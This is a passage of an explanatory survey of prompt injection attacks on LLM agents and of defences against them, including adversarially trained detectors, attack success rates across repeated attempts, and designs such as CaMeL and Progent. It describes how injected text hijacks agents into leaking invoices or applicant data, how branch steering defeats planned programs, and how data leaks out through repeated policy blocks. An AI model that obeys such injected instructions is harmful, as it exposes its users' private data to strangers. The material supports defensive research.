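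The next table shows results for the complete method under the stronger of the two searches. SecOPD is another recent training method, and GPT-OSS-20B is an open model that OpenAI has already trained on the instruction hierarchy.

| Model | As released | With an earlier training defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
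| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | No separate test | 10.0% |

The 92.5% is a poor result for the instruction hierarchy, at least in the form this model learned. It doesn't estimate how often the model would fail in general, because He and colleagues chose the 40 cases from those where fixed attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B.

PIPETTE's low rates on such cases are impressive, but the attacker was fairly weak. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks. It could see the agent's behaviour and respond to it, but it had no instructions about how to get round PIPETTE's checks and didn't use any knowledge of how the defence works. PIPETTE also collects all its attacks against the original model, so it would miss weaknesses that appear only after training. He and colleagues leave further rounds for later work.

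### A detector that trains against its attacker

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) do run further rounds, but they train a detector for web pages rather than the agent. They first train it on about 177,000 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 imitations of platforms such as email and social media. Slightly more than half are harmless, including pages with ordinary instructions.

The detector then learns to resist attacks on itself. An attacker can add text to a page that imitates the detector's output for a safe page. Before this stage, such text cut the detection rate of the larger of two versions to 17% in one test. Afterwards, both versions caught every attack in all 15 tests of this kind.

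In the last stage, one language model writes an injection for a page and another checks that it is a realistic attack. If the detector misses it, the attack becomes training data. The attacker keeps notes on what has worked and gets up to five attempts per page. After the detector trains on the successful attacks, the attacker starts again on the improved version. This resembles the procedure of Mądry and colleagues, but uses a language model's attempts instead of gradient steps.

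When Cao and colleagues allowed ten attempts per page on unfamiliar sites, the attacker got past the two versions of WARD on 3.1% and 5.6% of pages. With five attempts, the rate had been close to zero. In a separate test on text tasks such as summarising documents, a different attack program succeeded against WARD in about 3% of 1,700 cases, compared with 46% to 92% against three other detectors. WARD raised false alarms on about 0.25% of the steps that a web agent took on ordinary tasks.

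The separate test is the better evidence because the first test used the same attack program as the training. Ten attempts is also a small number. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the median successful search needed 46 queries to beat the detector PIGuard, so a limit of ten would have made PIGuard look much stronger than it was.

### One attempt or two hundred

Anthropic publishes the results of injection tests in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

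If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The Opus figures show that real attempts aren't independent. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attempts would have reached 79% after eight tries, but the attacks took 200 tries to reach 78.6%, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

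An average rate conceals such differences. Each row below has an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| How the cases differ | Chance of success within 100 attempts on a random case |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 1% chance in every case | 63% |
| One case in ten gives a 10% chance per attempt, the others none | 10% |
| One case in a hundred always fails to resist, the others never do | 1% |

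The upper limit is 63% for an attacker who doesn't improve, because differences between cases can only lower the figure. Attackers who learn from failures, like the entrants in the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, can exceed it.

The stranger at the timber merchant may get many attempts without doing anything more, because each customer's assistant that opens the page gives the attack another chance to work. A developer who notices repeated attacks can block them, but a single leaked invoice may go unnoticed.

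Anthropic's later figures are lower, but comparing them takes care. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded at a rate of 0.41% on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 2.09% on Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If these are rates per attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries on Fable 5 and a 99% chance on Opus 4.8. The true chances are probably lower, for the reason the table illustrates. Opus 4.8 also had a higher attack success rate than the older Opus 4.6, which had a rate of 0% in its coding test. The most likely explanation is that the attacks or the tasks had become harder rather than that the model had become worse.

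### Size, reasoning and the worst case

Some researchers hope that models will become robust as they grow more capable and reason for longer. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues as preliminary evidence that greater capability helps when a model also reasons deliberately. The PIPETTE experiments offer some support, since teaching Qwen3-4B to reason about the source of each instruction reduced successful attacks from 15 to 10 in 420 cases. The larger benefit was that the agent finished the user's task under attack 57% of the time, up from 45%.

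Extended reasoning evidently didn't make Opus 4.6 secure on a computer screen, although VentureBeat's figures include no comparison without it.

There is little evidence that making a model larger is enough to protect it. Shi and colleagues tested successive Gemini models from early 2024 onward and found that robustness did not improve along with general ability. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. This may be partly because a weak agent can fail at the attacker's task just as it fails at the user's, which makes it look secure. In He and colleagues' tests, the smallest of the three released models was the hardest to hijack. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B completed only half of the ordinary tasks and was the easiest to hijack.

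The newest commercial models seem harder to attack. The security company PromptArmor says that its benchmark *FrontierBreach* is the only one known to include a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company benefits from finding weaknesses that others miss, but if it is right, every other benchmark would have wrongly given that model a perfect score.

Lower success rates don't rule out a better attack. On the calendar task, the three programs succeeded against Gemini 2.5 in 0%, 59.6% and 94.6% of cases. The average is 51%, but an attacker who can try all three will use the one that succeeds 94.6% of the time. TAP found its best text for that task in 2,160 queries, half as many as on Gemini 2.0, so the best attack had not become harder to find.

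The success rate of replayed attacks fell from 92% to 18%, which suggests that attackers who only copy texts that worked on older models would still do much worse.

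## Can the design of an agent limit what an injection can do?

Detectors and training both try to stop attackers from fooling an agent's model. A developer can instead assume that someone will fool it, and design the rest of the agent so that a fooled model can do little harm. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) support this approach partly by citing image classifiers, for which adversarial examples were still an open problem after more than a decade. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and propose restricting the agent so that once it has read untrusted text, nothing in that text can trigger a harmful action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise treats the model as an unreliable part of a larger system.

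Limiting the harm through design was difficult for image classifiers because the label is their whole output, so a classifier that labels a cat as guacamole has already failed. Engineers can protect a larger system that uses the label, such as a car that also checks a map for stop signs, but most vision research tested the classifier alone. An agent's tool calls, however, go through ordinary software that can refuse to carry them out. Developers who rely on such refusals are in effect following Carlini's advice to choose problems that don't include adversarial examples.

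### Private data, strangers and a way out

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed some early restrictions. A model that reads untrusted text should have no tools that an attacker could abuse. If it might also handle private data, it should contact only services that won't leak the data, and it shouldn't produce links or images that point to unapproved addresses. Displaying an image can leak data without a click because the image is requested automatically, as in EchoLeak.

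In June 2025, Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta proposed a similar "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison wrote about that November.

The carpenter's assistant has all three, since it holds her invoices, reads strangers' comments and sends email. She could use one assistant for the web and another for her mail. The web assistant might still follow the instructions in the stranger's comment, but it would have no invoice to send. However, she would have to copy the delivery times into an email herself. This separation prevents only theft, so an agent that can delete files may still delete them on a stranger's orders, even if it can't send anything out.

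### One model plans and another reads

Willison's two-model pattern was meant to let a single assistant both read outside text and use tools. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller sits between them and stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can have the controller send VAR1 to a customer without ever receiving its contents. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it comes from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", because such an answer can't carry an instruction.

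With this design, only the quarantined model reads the stranger's comment on the timber merchant's page, and it can't search the carpenter's mailbox. Willison still called his solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that although the quarantined model can't choose an action, it can still supply a false value for one, such as the wrong email address.

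### CaMeL, line by line

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close this gap and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains the system with a request similar to the following one.

Suppose the carpenter tells her assistant to send her notes to the address in a document, a job sheet that several outside firms can edit. The planning model receives her request and a description of the tools, but not the job sheet. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language:

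```
sheet = read_document("job sheet")
address = ask_second_model("Find the email address", sheet)
notes = read_document("notes")
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It reads the job sheet and tags the contents as coming from outsiders.
2. It gives the job sheet to the second model, which has no tools, and accepts only an answer in the form of an email address. The address gets the same tag as the job sheet, because it came from there.
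3. It reads the notes and tags them with who may receive them.
4. Before sending, it checks the tags against a policy. For example, the policy might allow email to the carpenter's known contacts and require her approval for any other address.

If a stranger edits the job sheet to ask for the latest invoice, the agent won't fetch it, because the program has no line that fetches an invoice and nobody can add one after planning. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Outside text may affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't create a new one. This is the closest agents have come to the parameterised queries that protect databases, because in both the command is complete before the stranger's text arrives.

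The stranger could also try to make the second model return the stranger's own address. The program would then run as written but with the wrong recipient, and only the policy check could stop it. The tags record where an address came from, but not whether it is correct. The customer's real address comes from the same job sheet and has the same tag, so the assistant has to ask the carpenter about either address.

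*Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that offered strong guarantees without adding more AI to detect attacks.

### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Many agents don't need a planner that writes programs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs: Willison's pattern, the one CaMeL uses, and four simpler ones.

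| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get its own document wrongly accepted or rejected |
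| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query, but not the wording of the answer |

The last design is for attacks in the user's prompt, such as a customer trying to talk a sales chatbot into a discount. Map-reduce suits a request such as finding all of this month's invoices and emailing them to an accountant. A planted file could be included among the invoices, but it couldn't make the agent send anything else. The attacker might have achieved the same result by uploading a fake invoice.

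### Permissions that only shrink

Some requests can't be fully planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, the planner has no access to the list until the agent opens the email. Detectors did badly on open-ended tasks like this. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent work step by step as usual, but checks every tool call against a list of permissions and blocks any that aren't allowed.

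In their example, the first list permits only a search for the email from the colleague, Alice. Her to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, so a language model proposes permission to read emails and post to Slack. This needs approval because it would let the agent do more. When the agent learns which Slack account should get the summary, the model proposes limiting posts to that account. This change takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.

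One of the recent emails contains an injection that tells the agent to send the inbox to a stranger. Even if the injection gets the permission-proposing model to propose permission to send email, that would expand the agent's permissions and need approval. An SMT solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, checks whether a new list of permissions allows any call that the old one didn't. This guarantees that permissions can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion.

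Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the updates needed approval. But its guarantee doesn't show that the permissions are sensible, and a list that allows email to any address still lets the agent email the stranger. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people easily make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that Progent doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers. Developers can also set Progent to approve every expansion of the permissions automatically, which makes the guarantee worthless.

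### What the protection costs

CaMeL's loss of seven points on AgentDojo is at the low end of the published figures. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, each shared among several agents. Running CaMeL on every agent cut the share of tasks completed by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They had switched off all of CaMeL's policies, so this loss came from having to plan in advance.

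If the delivery times are missing from the merchant's page, an ordinary agent can open the price list instead. CaMeL can do this only if its plan already includes that step. The planner also needs a description of what each tool's output will look like, so developers must document every tool in more detail.

Policies further reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as without them. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because tasks such as paying a bill using the details in a file require the agent to act on information that a strict policy wouldn't trust.

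The policies added little security in this test. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan. In the other 47, the plan already contained an action that the attacker could use, but CaMeL without policies still resisted 138 of 141 attacks on one model. But these were AgentDojo's standard attacks. An attacker who knew the defence would concentrate on the actions already in the plan, where only a policy can help.

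In other comparisons, agents with weaker protection completed more tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent solved 59 and let at least 20 attacks through. CaMeL's 30% completion rate is far below the published 77%, perhaps partly because the researchers had to adapt its software to their test. On new test cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with a detector called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of tasks with the detector and 27.5% with CaMeL. These results favour the detector for everyday use, but earlier detectors with similar scores failed once attackers adapted to them.

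These defences can also take a lot of computation to run. In their survey, Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads. None was at once trustworthy, useful and fast. Some defences that restrict actions used up to three times the computation of an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

### Screens and teams of agents

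Planning in advance is hardest for agents that work through a screen, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write one long program that covers whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a successor, COBRA, which can use ordinary tools as well as clicks. It completed 36 of 86 tasks, up from 22 for the earlier design.

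An attacker can't add a step to such a program but can influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already had a step for handling cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's site. They also used gradients to alter an advertisement's pixels, creating an adversarial example like those used against image classifiers, and the quarantined model that read the screen returned false but plausible answers.

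Policies are of little use against branch steering, because the same click can accept cookies on one page and delete a file on another. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but these checks can also be fooled and offer no guarantee.

Teams of agents have a different weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a main agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, and protected each one with CaMeL. They planted an injection in the database and asked the main agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The main agent handled the database's contents safely as data, but put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, and planned an extra email to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

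Their remedy sends data separately from the request and blocks any request whose wording depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the remedy. These averages are weak evidence because GPT-5.5 resisted all of these fixed attacks without any defence. The job applications are better evidence because they show that a team can be insecure even if every agent in it is protected.

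### How this compares with a certified classifier

Certified defences for images also came with guarantees, but of a different kind.

| | Certified image classifier | Agent design such as CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | The label stays the same | Outside text can't add an action to the plan or send data where the policy forbids it |
| What the attacker may do | Change the image within a small bound | Write anything, at any length |
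| What has to be true | The calculation or checking software is correct | The user's request is trustworthy, and the interpreter, tags and policies are correct |
| What it leaves open | Whether the label is right | Whether the content is true, and which planned branch runs |
| Loss of usefulness | One network with a proof for 8/255 labels 45% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, against over 99% for the best ordinary network | From 7 points on AgentDojo to about half of the banking tasks |

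The agent guarantee holds however the attacker words the injection, because it depends on where text came from and not on what it contains. This is possible only because it makes no claim about the quarantined model, which may be misled by everything the attacker writes. Randomised smoothing proves something about the classifier's own answer, which is harder, so its guarantee covers only tiny changes to the image.

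The two also differ in how much of their security has been proved. CaMeL's designers gave good reasons for its security but no theorem about the whole system, and Garby and colleagues describe two leaks. One occurs because CaMeL tags a variable only when the program changes it. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the second step, so "rich" gets no tag even though it now reveals something about the balance, and the program can send it to anyone. The other leak occurs because CaMeL tries again after a policy blocks an action. Each block can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

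Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that closes such leaks. Roughly, they proved that changing data an observer isn't allowed to learn about doesn't change the probability of anything the observer can see, except whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language that doesn't deliberately override the tags, including programs a model writes while the agent is running. They checked the proof by computer, using the Lean language, and the theorem applies to the same interpreter that calls the model.

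Leaks like these are ordinary software bugs, which a programmer can find and fix. Nobody has been able to fix an image classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples that way.

### What an attacker can still do

CaMeL's most obvious gap is that, when carrying out the carpenter's original request, it could still send her customer a false delivery time taken from the stranger's comment. A policy restricting recipients would not prevent this, because the customer is the correct recipient, and a policy against sending text from the page would block the task she asked for.

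An agent's design offers less protection when the user lets a document decide what the agent should do. The agent that Garby and colleagues built in their new language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Both failures were on a task in which the agent had to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent's program had marked the file as trusted, because otherwise it couldn't have made any payment. Garby and colleagues found similar cases in the tests of three other systems, and regard them as a limit of tracking where data came from.

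A planner can undo the design's protection. In another case, a user asked CaMeL, with its policies off, to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The planner wrote a program that matched each possible instruction to a tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the actions. Users can accidentally give a stranger the same control by pasting the stranger's text into their own request, which all these designs treat as trustworthy.

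Policies are also hard to get right. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for cloud permissions, so he is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about such rules. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies apply to one action at a time. They can't easily express a rule about a whole run, such as a requirement that every cancelled order eventually lead to a refund.

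When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the user has to decide, and people tire of deciding. In 2023 Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. Two years later he gave the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Progent's requests for approval are rare, which is an advantage because users may still read them.

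Even a careful user needs reliable information to judge a request. When the assistant asks the carpenter whether to send her notes to an address she has never seen, she would have to phone the customer rather than reread the job sheet, which the stranger may have changed.
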